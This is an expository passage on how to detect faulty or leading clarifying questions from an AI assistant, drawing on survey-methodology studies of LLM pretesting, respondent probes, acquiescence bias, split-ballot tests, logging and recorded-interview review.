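The expert was very strict. She found an average of 12 faults per question on a form with 27 boxes, and the researchers don't treat her judgements as the truth. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed with one another on only about 72% of decisions. The 22% therefore partly reflects one person's low threshold for marking a fault. Sturgis and his co-authors, by contrast, knew which faults they had planted, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

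GPT-4 was especially likely to fail to flag questions that asked two things at once, left out possible answers or made one answer sound more acceptable. It caught surface problems with the wording more reliably. In the original customer-records question, it might well have flagged "outdated" but missed the slant towards yes and the lack of an archive option.

Newer models may do better. On the 30-question subset, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62% of the faults that can bias answers, such as sensitive or slanted wording, compared with 21% for GPT-4. The other experts averaged 67%. Claude also raised more flags that the first expert didn't confirm, and did worse than GPT-4 on some purely linguistic faults.

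The problems a checker reports can change whenever its model does. In late 2023, Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, gave two versions of ChatGPT 262 survey questions and asked for up to five features of each that might lead people to interpret it differently. GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more likely than GPT-3.5 to mention leading wording. The models also listed five features for every question, including well-tested ones, and 98% of these lists mentioned vagueness. A checker told to look for problems will probably find some, so developers should let it say that a question is fine.

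Better instructions can reduce false alarms. Roberts and her co-authors cite a 2024 conference presentation by Tao and colleagues, who had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro review 66 questions. The model did better when its instructions included examples of both flawed and flawless questions, and combining the results of several runs made it less likely to report faults that weren't there.

A checker could also put the draft question to simulated managers. If nearly all of them say yes, the wording may be pushing them toward that answer. The evidence that this works is weak. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tested GPT-4.1 by having it imitate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and recording its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The model ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but not by how much the answers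 varied (0.31, which could be due to chance). The simulated residents also agreed with one another more than real residents did, so simulated managers might nearly all say yes even when the wording isn't pushing them.

### How many faults get through?

If 28.7% of an assistant's questions had multiple parts, as InterviewBot's did, 287 out of 1,000 would be faulty. A checker that found 75% of them would catch about 215 and miss 72, so about 7% of all the questions would still be faulty when people saw them. This assumes that the detection rate for planted faults in survey questions also holds for these questions, and that the assistant repairs every question the checker catches.

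The table shows how much depends on these assumptions. The lower detection rates come from the students and GPT-4 in the comparison with the expert.

| Share of faults caught | Faulty questions left if every repair works | Faulty questions left if 80% of repairs work |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72 | 115 |
| 37% | 181 | 202 |
| 22% | 224 | 236 |

The 75% rate may not hold for an assistant's questions, partly because their faults are different. GPT-4 often missed multi-part questions in the students' drafts. Counting question marks would catch many of InterviewBot's multi-part turns, but not "Shall I remove the old records and update the mailing list?" An assistant's questions can also rest on false claims about the files, which a test based on ordinary survey questions wouldn't cover.

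The checker may also miss the same faults as the assistant. When drafting, the assistant's model will often avoid faults it can recognise, so the faults that remain will tend to be ones it doesn't recognise. A checker that uses the same model will probably do worse on these than on faults that a researcher planted. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4o not to mix several requirements in one question, it still did so in 12 of 30 questions, and there is little reason to expect another copy of GPT-4o to flag those questions.

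A model from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 83% of their decisions about the 30 questions, more than the experts did. This is partly because both raised few flags, which makes agreement likely even by chance. But on a measure that corrects for this, the two models scored 0.73, while no pair of experts scored above 0.53. Two checkers that each miss 25% of the 287 faults, or about 72, would together miss only about 18 if their misses were independent, but all 72 if they missed the same ones.

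A third problem is that an automated checker needs context, just as a human reviewer does. Developers could give it a summary written by the assistant, but if the assistant has overlooked the subscriptions, the summary will leave them out too. The checker should therefore be able to read the files and the conversation directly. This takes longer, and it gives a second system access to the customers' data.

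Even a checker that applied its rules perfectly might pass questions that people misunderstand. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, point out that survey researchers follow rules such as writing simply and avoiding biased words, but few test whether people understand the resulting questions. An automated checker would enforce the same rules, with just as little evidence that they help people understand.

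### Repairs that make questions worse

A rewrite can introduce new faults. In *ChatGPTest*, an early trial of GPT-4 as a survey pretester, Olivos and Liu (2024) asked it to improve seven questions known to be hard to understand. One asked about "somatic" pain over the past four weeks. GPT-4 sensibly explained the pain in plainer words, but it also changed "4 weeks" to "past month", which could mean the last 30 days or the last calendar month. In another case, Olivos and Liu thought GPT-4's version was simpler than a human expert's.

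GPT-4 also reported faults that didn't exist. A student had asked how often people spent time in natural environments, with the options "never", "1–2 days a week" and "3–4 days a week". GPT-4 correctly pointed out that the options left out people who go more often. But in another run it wrongly claimed that the options overlapped, saying that somebody who goes two days a week could choose either of the last two. An assistant that acted on this objection would have changed a part of the question that was fine.

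People seem to accept rewritten questions. Adhikari, Cannanure and colleagues (2025) showed 116 South Africans two versions of an American survey on climate change, the original and one that language models had adapted for South Africa. The participants liked the adapted questions slightly better, though people can prefer a question and still misunderstand it.

Unnecessary rewrites matter most when the assistant is already good. As in the audit, *p* is the fault rate, *s* the checker's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate. If *r* is the chance that a repair works and *b* the chance that rewriting a sound question spoils it, the fault rate after one round of checking is

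*p*(1 − *sr*) + (1 − *p*)*fb*.

Suppose that the checker catches 75% of faulty questions and that 80% of the repairs work. Suppose also that it flags 10% of sound questions, and that rewriting introduces a fault into one in ten of those. Checking would then lower a fault rate of 28.7% to about 12%, but would lower a rate of 2% only to 1.8%. If the checker flagged 15% of sound questions, the 2% rate would rise to 2.3%. Checking the rewrites again would catch some of the new faults. Developers could also have the assistant keep its original wording unless the checker identifies a specific fault and the rewrite removes it.

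A rewritten question can pass every check and still be useless. Suppose the assistant drafts "Twelve of these customers spent more than £10,000 each before they stopped ordering. Should I keep their records and archive the rest?" A strict checker may object that the question suggests an answer. The assistant could satisfy it with "How would you like me to proceed?", which avoids assumptions, jargon and slant but leaves out the 12 customers, so the manager has to work out what the choices are. Developers could discourage such questions by adding to the checklist, "Will the assistant know what to do after any likely answer?" The bland version fails this test, because the manager may well reply "just tidy it up".

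### A person as the checker

People can also approve questions during a conversation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research*, tried this with 17 people, mostly novice researchers, who each led a video interview of 15 to 30 minutes. One member of the research team played the interviewee. Another joined as a co-interviewer and entered the interviewee's answers into GPT-4o, which suggested one to three follow-up questions each time. The co-interviewer decided which ones to ask and when. The lead interviewers learned only afterwards that an AI had written the questions.

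The interviewers generally found the questions relevant, and several said the co-interviewer had picked up points they had missed. Timing was the main weakness. One interviewer had been building up to an important question when the co-interviewer asked it early, so there was "basically nothing left to talk about". Others didn't know whether the co-interviewer had finished, so they waited. Some questions were off topic or too general, even though a person had chosen them.

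Several interviewers wanted to approve the AI's questions before anyone asked them. One suggested that the AI should "raise its hand" and wait. The researchers also propose a "hold" option, so that an interviewer can save a good question for later. An assistant could use the same option when the manager is busy fixing an urgent invoice, and hold a well-worded question about old records until the afternoon.

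The same team's *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), which appears to draw on the same 17 sessions, describes the drawbacks of live approval. Participants worried that an interviewer who keeps glancing at suggestions will look uninterested. They also weren't sure who would be responsible for an offensive question. One said she would blame herself if she had built the AI for interviews, but would expect mistakes from a general-purpose model. The researchers recommend an "approve, hold or skip" control and a record of how people used the AI's suggestions.

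These papers show that a person can relay an AI's questions in real time, but not how many faults the person catches. The researchers didn't count the bad questions that the co-interviewer withheld or let through, and they had no comparison group in which GPT-4o asked its questions directly. The co-interviewer also had nothing else to do. A lead interviewer who had to listen, think of the next question and review the AI's drafts would probably catch fewer faults.

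With an assistant, the company also has to decide who checks the questions. The manager can't, because reading the draft would be the same as being asked the question. If 5,000 managers each get 20 questions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each question, the company needs about 104 full-time reviewers. If reviewers check only the deletion questions, which are one in 50, and spend two minutes on each, the company needs eight or nine.

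Reviewers may also stop reading closely after approving a few hundred sound questions in a row. The company could mix in some drafts with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as the software keeps those drafts from reaching the managers. The same test would work for an automated checker. The test would give the company a detection rate for its own assistant's questions, which would be more useful than a rate taken from survey research.

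### Is the delay worth it?

The simulated interviews and reviews in *LLMs for survey pretesting* took just under an hour for a 20-question survey, or up to three minutes per question, and cost a few dollars in total. GPT-4 completed Willis and Lessler's form in less than a minute per question, while the expert took about 15 minutes. Both methods would save survey researchers a lot of time, but a manager in the middle of a conversation may find even a minute too long. At three dollars for 20 questions, checking all 100,000 of the managers' daily questions would cost $15,000 a day, while checking only the deletion questions would cost $300. A shorter checklist would be faster and cheaper.

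To compare the delay with the benefit, assume as before that a faulty routine question wastes a minute and a faulty deletion question an hour. If the checker catches 75% of faults and every repair works, it saves this much time per question:

| Type of question | Fault rate before the check | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 28.7% | 13 seconds |
| Routine | 2% | 0.9 seconds |
| Deletion | 10% | 270 seconds |
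| Deletion | 1% | 27 seconds |

A five-second check is worthwhile in every case except routine questions from an assistant that rarely makes mistakes. A two-minute human review takes up about 240 seconds of people's time, because the manager waits while the reviewer works, so it is barely worthwhile for deletion questions with a fault rate of 10% and wasteful at 1%. These figures leave out harm that can't be measured in minutes, such as permanently losing records that the accounts department needs for a tax inspection.

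The manager doesn't always have to wait while a question is reviewed. The assistant can send the deletion question for review and meanwhile do work that the manager can easily undo, such as marking possible duplicates. Delaying the deletion by two minutes will do no harm, since the records have been in the database for years.

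## Can understanding be tested during the conversation?

A checker, whether a person or a program, can only guess what "outdated" means to the manager. The manager knows and is already in the conversation, so the assistant could ask. Survey researchers have done something similar since the 1960s by asking some respondents to explain their answers during the survey. The technique later became part of the cognitive interview.

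### Random probes

In 1966, the sociologist Howard Schuman described a method he called the random probe. After a closed question (one with fixed answer options), the interviewer asks some respondents to explain the option they chose. *Random Probes of GSS Questions* (Smith, 1988) reports that Schuman's survey had 200 questions and that each respondent got probes on ten of them, chosen at random. With 1,000 respondents, a plan like this yields about 50 explanations of each question, and each person gives ten extra answers.

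A coder scored each explanation by trying to predict from it which option the person had picked. A clear explanation that led to a correct prediction got the best score, and a missing explanation or one that led to a wrong prediction got the worst. Schuman left out explanations that only repeated the chosen option, because they don't show whether the person understood the question.

Smith tried the method on 25 questions from the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers used neutral prompts such as "I see, why do you say that?" The predictions were correct 87% of the time, the same rate as in Schuman's study. The worst result was 55%, for a question that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

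A coder can predict an answer correctly even when the respondent has misunderstood the question. Researchers meant a question about being afraid to walk alone at night to measure fear of crime, but one respondent talked about loose dogs and a highway. A coder could easily predict the answer from that, although the person wasn't thinking about crime. Similarly, suppose an assistant plans to delete everyone who hasn't ordered for two years, and a manager says yes because "those emails keep bouncing". That explains the yes but doesn't fit the plan. The assistant should therefore compare the explanation with what it is about to do.

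If an assistant probed one question in 20, the same share as Schuman, each of the 5,000 managers would explain one answer a day. No audit with volunteers can match that many explanations from real managers with real databases. As in an audit, the explanations would mostly show how well the question generator works, and seldom whether a particular wording is clear.

Some probes can target unexpected answers instead of being random. Smith suggested that computer-assisted surveys could probe one in 20 of the people whose answers fitted an expected pattern, and everyone whose answers didn't. An assistant could likewise probe a few routine answers and every surprising one, such as a user agreeing to delete records that the accounts department opened yesterday.

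### Probes on the web

Web surveys have no interviewer, so researchers write the probes in advance and show them on the screen, a method called web probing. Behr and Neuert (2023) report that people skip more probes and give shorter answers than in a face-to-face interview, and that the survey can't follow up on incomplete answers. But they also report that web probing and face-to-face cognitive interviews find very similar problems and lead to the same revisions.

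An AI can follow up an incomplete answer, so it might combine the scale of web probing with some of an interviewer's flexibility. It also has to choose when to probe. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, tested the timing with three questions about quality of life, giving some people each probe straight after the question and others the same probe later in the survey. The later group needed more time to recall the question, and for one of the three probes they gave fewer answers that researchers could interpret. When they answered in their own words, they were also more likely to borrow ideas from the questions in between.

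An assistant that waits until the evening to ask what the manager meant by "outdated" may therefore get a misleading answer. If they spent the afternoon repairing email addresses, the manager may sincerely say that "outdated" meant bounced addresses. An early probe is also more useful because the assistant can still change its plan.

### Paraphrase and the 1,800-person experiment

The assistant can check more quickly by paraphrasing the answer and asking whether it has understood: "You want these archived, not deleted?" Barari and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 1,800 participants, published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026. They asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, and participants' main news source and occupation, and randomly assigned participants to three groups.

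The control group got no follow-ups. In the confirmation group, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and then asked whether the category was right, for example whether the answer was about the cost of living. People who said no, or whose answer the chatbot couldn't sort, usually chose from a list instead. In the third group, the chatbot asked people to elaborate, or to rephrase an answer that seemed off topic.

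On the two opinion topics, where the researchers could compare open answers, the requests to elaborate raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points and the share that included an explanation by about 35. But the chatbot asked for more after at least 96% of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it could identify which answers needed elaboration. The extra words also seldom seemed to add new ideas. *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* (Barari, Slowinski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from the same group, found no improvement in the answers of people using phones, which is relevant to a manager who replies on a phone between meetings.

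These probes were mostly about the answer, whereas a cognitive interviewer also asks what the respondent thought the question meant. Sometimes the answer alone shows that the person misunderstood. One person, asked what kind of work they did in the job where they worked the most hours, replied "per week 35 hours". The chatbot said there might have been a misunderstanding and asked again about the type of work. But if the manager misunderstood a question and just answered "yes", the assistant couldn't tell from the answer.

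The follow-ups also took time and put some people off:

| | No follow-ups | Confirmation | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of chat | 2.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| People who dropped out | 43 | 64 | 88 |
| Dropouts as a share of those who started | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The dropout figures come from the online appendix. The article assigns the 88 dropouts to the confirmation group, apparently by mistake, since its analysis links only elaboration to a significant rise in dropouts, and only at the first question. Among people who finished, those asked to elaborate rated the survey slightly worse, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while confirmation made no difference. People who left in annoyance gave no rating, so the true drop in ratings is probably somewhat larger.

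### When people agree too easily

The participants confirmed nearly all of the chatbot's readings, but three human coders who sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question agreed with far fewer. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many wrong readings the participants accepted. It assumes that the coders were always right and that the participants confirmed every correct reading.

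| Question | Confirmed by participants | Correct according to coders | Wrong readings that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's main problem | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| Economy: good or bad | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Economy: reasons | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of the content. They also found that coders put 10 to 40% of answers under "none of the above", while participants chose it less than 5% of the time.

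Both comparisons probably exaggerate the bias. The coders saw only a few typed words, but the participants knew what they had meant, so some of the "wrong" readings may have been right. And people who accepted the chatbot's first suggestion never saw the list with "none of the above" on it. To measure the bias properly, researchers would have to propose readings they knew were wrong and count how many people accepted them.

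Still, even a moderate bias makes a confirmation much less useful. Suppose an assistant has misunderstood ten managers out of 100, and managers accept 80% of wrong paraphrases. Eight of the ten will say "yes, that's right". If the other 90 also confirm, the assistant has misunderstood 8.2% of the 98 managers who said yes, which is only slightly below the original 10%. But it now has two yeses from each of those eight managers, and so more reason to go ahead with the wrong plan.

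The experiment took place in July 2024 with a model from the GPT-3 family. Today's models would probably sort the answers better, so fewer people would be shown a wrong reading that they could accept. But people wouldn't necessarily be more willing to object when a reading is wrong, and they may even trust a fluent paraphrase more.

In an earlier study, *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (2023), Cuevas, Brown and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar behaviour. They had a chatbot interview employees of a large technology company about priorities for AI. In one group of 122, the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ended by summarising the conversation and asking whether the summary was right. All but seven agreed, and the researchers saw this check as a promising way to validate findings.

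Excellent summaries could produce a 94% agreement rate, but so could mediocre summaries shown to agreeable employees. Cuevas and colleagues don't report comparing the summaries with the conversations or showing anyone a deliberately wrong summary. Each summary covered three topics with two follow-ups each, so employees had to approve everything in it with a single yes. Someone who noticed one small error at the end of a 14-minute chat might well have let it pass. The Barari experiment, which had coders to compare with, suggests such endorsements are weak evidence.

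### Checks that a yes can't pass

Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no confirmation with a list of categories, with the chatbot's interpretation marked as the suggested choice. For the manager, the list might be "delete permanently", "archive" and "leave alone". The manager can then disagree more easily, by picking another option without telling the assistant that it is wrong. But marking one option as suggested may bring back some of the bias, so for deletions it would be safer to mark none.

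The assistant can also have the manager restate the choice by asking, "What will happen to these records when I go ahead?" The manager can't answer this just by agreeing, but after reading "delete permanently" can type "you'll delete them permanently" without having thought about the invoices. Schuman's rule about repetition applies here too, so the assistant shouldn't count such a reply as a sign of understanding.

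An answer is harder to parrot when it's about a case the question didn't mention. After proposing a permanent deletion, the assistant could ask, "If one of these customers phones next month about an old invoice, will you be able to look it up here?" The correct answer is no. A manager who tends to agree will say yes, which shows that the assistant has to explain. The assistant could also show three customers who only just meet the rule and ask which ones the manager wants to keep.

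A third option is to ask the question again in other words. If the manager has agreed to delete all 1,140 customers, the assistant might ask, "Are there any you may need to contact again?" A yes to both questions reveals a conflict, although it doesn't show which answer is mistaken. Two different answers can also both be sincere. In the study by Su and colleagues, participants took the same position on both versions of a dilemma only a third of the time. When answers conflict, the assistant should therefore stop and discuss them rather than simply go with the later one.

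Neither of the two chatbot studies tested these stricter checks, so they don't show how many misunderstandings the checks would catch. The time the checks would take is easier to estimate. In the Barari experiment, requests to elaborate lengthened the median chat by about two minutes for up to four follow-ups, or roughly 30 seconds each. Under the earlier assumptions, a deletion question that misleads one manager in ten wastes six minutes on average, so a 30-second check is worthwhile if it catches more than one misunderstanding in 12. A routine question with the same fault wastes only six seconds on average, so a 30-second check would take more time than it saved even if it caught every misunderstanding.

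Frequent checks would also be tiresome. A manager who answered 20 questions a day and had to restate every answer would spend ten minutes daily on restating, and would probably learn to type whatever ended the check fastest. One random probe a day, plus a restatement before every permanent deletion, would take less than a minute on most days.

### Wording experiments in ordinary use

Probes can show what one manager understood. To find out whether a kind of wording pushes managers in general towards yes, researchers would need a split-ballot experiment, which a company could run while people use the assistant. Each time a deletion question came up, the software would randomly choose between two templates, or between two instructions to the question generator. One instruction might be to begin with what the manager will lose, and the other to begin with what the manager will gain.

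The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of managers who say yes to each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers. The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. If one version gets 50% yeses and the other 55%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per version. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough answers if each manager gets 100 deletion questions in a year of 250 working days, as assumed earlier.

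| Shift from 50% | Answers per version | With 5,000 managers | With one manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | under an hour | 1.8 years |
| 10 points | 385 | less than half a day | 8 years |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 1.6 days | 31 years |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 10 days | 196 years |

Many users together can therefore reveal a small bias within days, but a single principal never could. Even after a year, with 50 answers per version, one manager's answers would reliably reveal only a shift of about 26 points or more. In practice the test would be even less sensitive, because the formula assumes independent answers to comparable questions, while one manager's answers would concern different records and reflect the same habits.

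A detected shift also doesn't show which version is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that only factual questions have true answers that researchers can, at least in theory, find from another source. The manager's decision has no such answer. If 50% agree to deletion under one wording and 55% under another, either group may include more people who misunderstood.

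If the company just keeps the version that gets more yeses, it will select for persuasive questions. It therefore needs a separate standard, such as the share of managers who ask for a deleted record back. Such requests are rare, so this takes somewhat more data. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 answers for each version.

### One manager, asked repeatedly

Asking the same question many times is a poor way for an assistant with one principal to make up for the small numbers. If it asks again after ten minutes, the manager will remember the first answer and may repeat it to be consistent. If it waits six months, the manager may have forgotten the answer, but the customers, the archive and the company's plans may have changed, so a different answer could be a sensible response to new facts. Repetition is also irritating, and it was the most common failure in the worst-rated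 AI interviews that Ivey and colleagues read.

When an assistant works for one manager, it makes more sense to learn about wording from experiments with many other users, and to try this manager's patience only with a few direct checks of decisions that matter. The assistant could also reuse what it learns from these checks. If the manager explains once that "inactive" means "no orders and no subscription", the assistant can use the word that way from then on, as long as it shows the definition when something important depends on it.

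Live tests also need consent. Participants in the Barari experiment first read that they might be randomly assigned to get follow-up questions from an AI chatbot, and they could decline. Managers who use an assistant at work may never have agreed to anything similar, and may feel unable to refuse if their employer chose the software.

A probe is easier to justify than a wording experiment because it can protect the manager who answers it. The experiment mainly helps future users, and half the managers get whichever version turns out to be worse. The company could tell managers about the experiment, let them opt out, and keep "permanently" deleted records in a hidden backup until it ends. But managers who know about the experiment may read the questions more carefully than usual, which would make a harmful wording look safer than it is.

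## What can logs and sampled review catch afterwards?

Some faulty questions will get past the audit, the checker and any test of understanding during the conversation. A company can still look for them later if it keeps a log of what the assistant asked and did. It needs the log because a question that an AI wrote for one manager exists only in that conversation, whereas researchers can look up a fixed survey question in the questionnaire.

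### What to put in the log

Suppose the assistant asked "Shall I remove the outdated records so that the database stays accurate?", the manager said yes, and ten months later the accounts department can't find an invoice. To work out what went wrong, a reviewer would need all of this:

| Entry in the log | What the reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact wording, with any answer options in the order shown | Whether the question was vague or slanted, which a summary like "asked permission to tidy records" would hide |
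| Earlier messages, and the files as they were at the time | Whether the question's assumptions were true, and whether the manager had already answered it |
| Versions of the model, instructions and settings | Whether the current assistant could still make the mistake, and which other questions may share it |
| Rejected drafts and the checker's verdicts | Whether the checker missed the fault or a rewrite introduced it |
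| The manager's exact answer and when it came | Whether the answer fitted the question, and whether the manager had time to read it |
| The commands that the assistant then ran | Whether the assistant did what it had asked permission to do |
| Decisions that the assistant made without asking | Which questions it should have asked but didn't |

The log needs a copy of at least the records that each command changes. Once the assistant has deleted 1,140 customer records, nobody can check in the database whether 60 of those customers had subscriptions, because the deletion removed that information too.

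Decisions that the assistant makes without asking are harder to record because there is no question to store. The software can log every command that changes data and link it to the question in which the user authorised it. Any command without a link is one that the assistant decided to run without asking.

Ordinary software should write the log, because the assistant's own account would probably leave out whatever the assistant had overlooked.

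### Disclosure rules and legal duties

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) updated its rules for AI in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of any question whose results they report, any earlier context that might influence the answers, and their instructions to chatbots. They must also say what an AI did in the study and at which steps people checked its work.

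Researchers with a fixed questionnaire can follow the rule on wording by publishing the questionnaire. If an AI asks 5,000 people ten questions each in its own words, there may be 50,000 wordings, and only the log contains them. The code also covers scripts that guide AI interviews, so some researchers may publish just the guide and the prompts, which would not show readers the questions the AI actually asked.

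In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report that AAPOR commissioned, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call the full archive of an AI's interviews the primary means of checking afterwards how much they varied. They want researchers to say whether the archive can be released. They also encourage researchers to report the model's version, the prompts, the settings and the dates of use, and to record these during the study because some are hard to reconstruct later. These extra disclosures are voluntary, and researchers who rent an interviewing tool may not be able to make them, since vendors often don't reveal which model they use.

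AAPOR's code will probably change again soon. AAPOR will no longer wait five years between reviews, because AI is developing too quickly, according to its summary of the changes (2026). Market researchers have similar rules. The 2025 edition of their international code requires them to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

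These rules don't apply to an assistant that asks a manager what to delete, because that isn't research. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require those systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. An AI that interviews job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a customer database probably wouldn't, so the company may have to decide for itself how long to keep its log. Six months would be too short for the missing invoice, which nobody noticed for ten months.

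### Tracing a question back to its cause

Some designers build the log into the interviewer itself. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that rates the participant after each answer on a four-level scale from novice to expert, and notes the evidence for the rating. It then writes a question to suit that level and, in a separate step, checks that the question doesn't reword an earlier one. A running record links the answer, the estimated level, the question and the result of the check.

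If a question is too technical for a participant, a reviewer can use this record to see whether the AI overestimated the person's expertise or judged it correctly but wrote a bad question. In a trial with 246 participants, the AI's estimates exactly matched independent reports of their expertise 78.9% of the time, so reviewers would have many wrong estimates to trace. But the trial tested how well the AI adapted its questions and what participants thought of them, not whether reviewers could use the record to find faults.

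The customer database assistant could keep a similar chain. Its log might show that the manager complained about storage costs, so the assistant concluded that "tidy" meant "delete" and therefore didn't offer archiving. Reviewers should treat such notes with some caution, because the model writes them itself and the reason it gives may not be what led to the question.

### Privacy

A detailed log contains a lot of personal information. Unlike the questions in a fixed questionnaire, an AI's questions may contain some of it too, because they can repeat what people have said, as in "You mentioned that your divorce made money tight. Is that why you cancelled?" If researchers remove the mention of the divorce before they publish the transcript, readers can't see the question's exact wording or judge whether it was tactless or leading.

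AAPOR also tells researchers to destroy information that identifies people as soon as they no longer need it, and to consider how easily AI tools might identify people from what remains. A company could follow this principle by keeping the full log for a limited time and then only the wording, the versions and the reviewers' verdicts, without names. For permanent deletions, it might keep the full log longer, since mistakes can take months to be noticed. But if the manager wanted the records gone for legal reasons, a copy in the log would defeat the purpose, so the assistant should mention the copy when it asks the manager about the deletion.

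Adeseye's group ran the model on their own computers, so the answers didn't have to go to an outside provider. A company that rents a model should find out whether the provider may reuse the logs. MRS and Esomar's *Client Data, AI, and the Boundaries of Consent*, a note from two research associations, says the industry used to assume that transcripts and similar material belonged only to the client, but that AI tools have reopened the question.

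If the company can use the log to find out which manager approved a bad deletion, some managers may refuse every request to be safe. The company could promise to use the log only to evaluate the assistant.

### Recorded interviews

Survey organisations have reviewed samples of recorded interviews for more than 25 years. In computer audio-recorded interviewing (CARI), the interviewer's laptop records parts of the interview, and a reviewer listens to them later. *The Evolution of Audio Recording in Field Surveys* (Thissen, Sattaluri and colleagues, 2008) says that a national survey in the United States first used CARI in 1999. The recordings help survey managers to catch interviewers who invent answers, and to hear how other interviewers read questions and follow them up.

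Thissen, Park and Nguyen (2013), in *Computer Audio Recording*, describe the Census Bureau's first live use of its current system, in a test of questions for the American Community Survey in late 2010 and early 2011:

| | Telephone | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or partial interviews | 4,523 | 6,384 |
| Respondents who agreed to recording | 88.5% | 64.8% |
| Interviews that coders reviewed | 727 | 701 |
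| Reviewed share of all interviews | 16% | 11% |

The coders listened to about 35 short recordings per interview. When asked which features they valued most, they mentioned the image of the interviewer's screen, which showed the answer the interviewer had entered and the exact wording of the question, including the parts the computer had filled in. Coders therefore found it useful to have the exact wording beside the recording, even though the survey had a script.

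People who refuse to be recorded may differ from those who agree. *Using Computer-Assisted Recorded Interviewing to Enhance Field Monitoring and Improve Data Quality* (Fee, Welton and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 66% of households in another Census Bureau survey agreed to be recorded. Of the interviews without consent to record, 8% were in a language other than English, compared with 3% of the interviews with consent. The recordings may therefore leave out people who are especially likely to have trouble with the wording.

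Consent to recording also depended almost as much on the interviewer as on the household. Some interviewers may ask more persuasively, but the 2008 article warns that others may use the respondent's right to refuse to hide their own bad habits. To prevent an assistant from doing the same, the software should record every conversation by default, and only the manager should be able to opt out.

The same article reports how often reviewers found problems in 5,600 cases:

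| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Small change to the wording | 3.9% |
| Inappropriate probe | 1.5% |
| Feedback that wasn't neutral | 1.4% |
| Large change to the wording | 1.3% |
| Doubts about whether the interview was genuine | 0.2% |

These rates look surprisingly low next to the recordings that Yu and colleagues analysed, in which interviewers changed the meaning of three questions in 19 to 61% of cases. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the reviewers listened for and how strict they were, so a company can compare its assistant's fault rate with a published one only if both sets of reviewers used the same rules.

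Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same rules. In the pilot that Fee and colleagues describe, two coders gave a question exactly the same codes only 43% of the time. This was partly because of the form, which, for example, let coders choose up to three of nine options to describe problems with the recording. They agreed on only 19% of these descriptions. A short list of yes-or-no questions, like the one suggested earlier for audits, should produce more agreement.

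### Does feedback improve the questions?

Reviews are more useful if interviewers hear about the results quickly. *Science and survey management*, an article published by Statistics Canada, describes a 2014 experiment with 291 interviewers on a large national study. Half of them received rapid feedback. Coders reviewed every fifth short household interview by these interviewers, then sent them a report and a link to the recordings. After the first review, the interviewer also discussed the results with a mentor. From the third review on, the two talked only if the coders had found problems.

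In each household, one person answered for everybody, and selected members later answered similar questions privately on a computer. The researchers treated the private answers as more accurate, though not perfect, and compared the two sets on three key facts. The answers matched in 93%, 95% and 89% of cases with feedback, compared with 88%, 92% and 85% without it. Feedback reduced mismatches by about a quarter to two-fifths.

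Edwards, Sun and Hubbard then tried rapid feedback with 122 interviewers on a survey of medical spending, and the same article reports their results. They coded one interview just before the feedback and the next one after it:

| How interviewers asked the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as instructed | 33.4% | 43.4% |
| With changes that kept the meaning | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| With changes that altered the meaning | 9.8% | 3.7% |

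Interviewers altered the meaning less than half as often after feedback. But this result comes from a single interview straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

An AI's improvement could last longer than an interviewer's or disappear faster. Interviewers can learn from a mentor's comments, but a model usually won't change unless developers alter its instructions, settings or training. If the developers tell the assistant always to offer archiving, the instruction will still be there next year, and the change will apply to all 5,000 managers at once. But the next version of the model may follow the instruction less closely, so developers should add each faulty case from the log to the situations in their audit.

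### Software that reviews every recording

People can listen to only a small share of recordings, so researchers have built software to screen them all. *Applying Machine Learning to the Evaluation of Interviewer Performance* (Sun and Yan, 2023) describes a system that counts the speakers, transcribes the speech and compares the transcript with the scripted question. The interviewer may have invented the answer if the system detects fewer than two voices, or changed the question if the transcript is far from the script.

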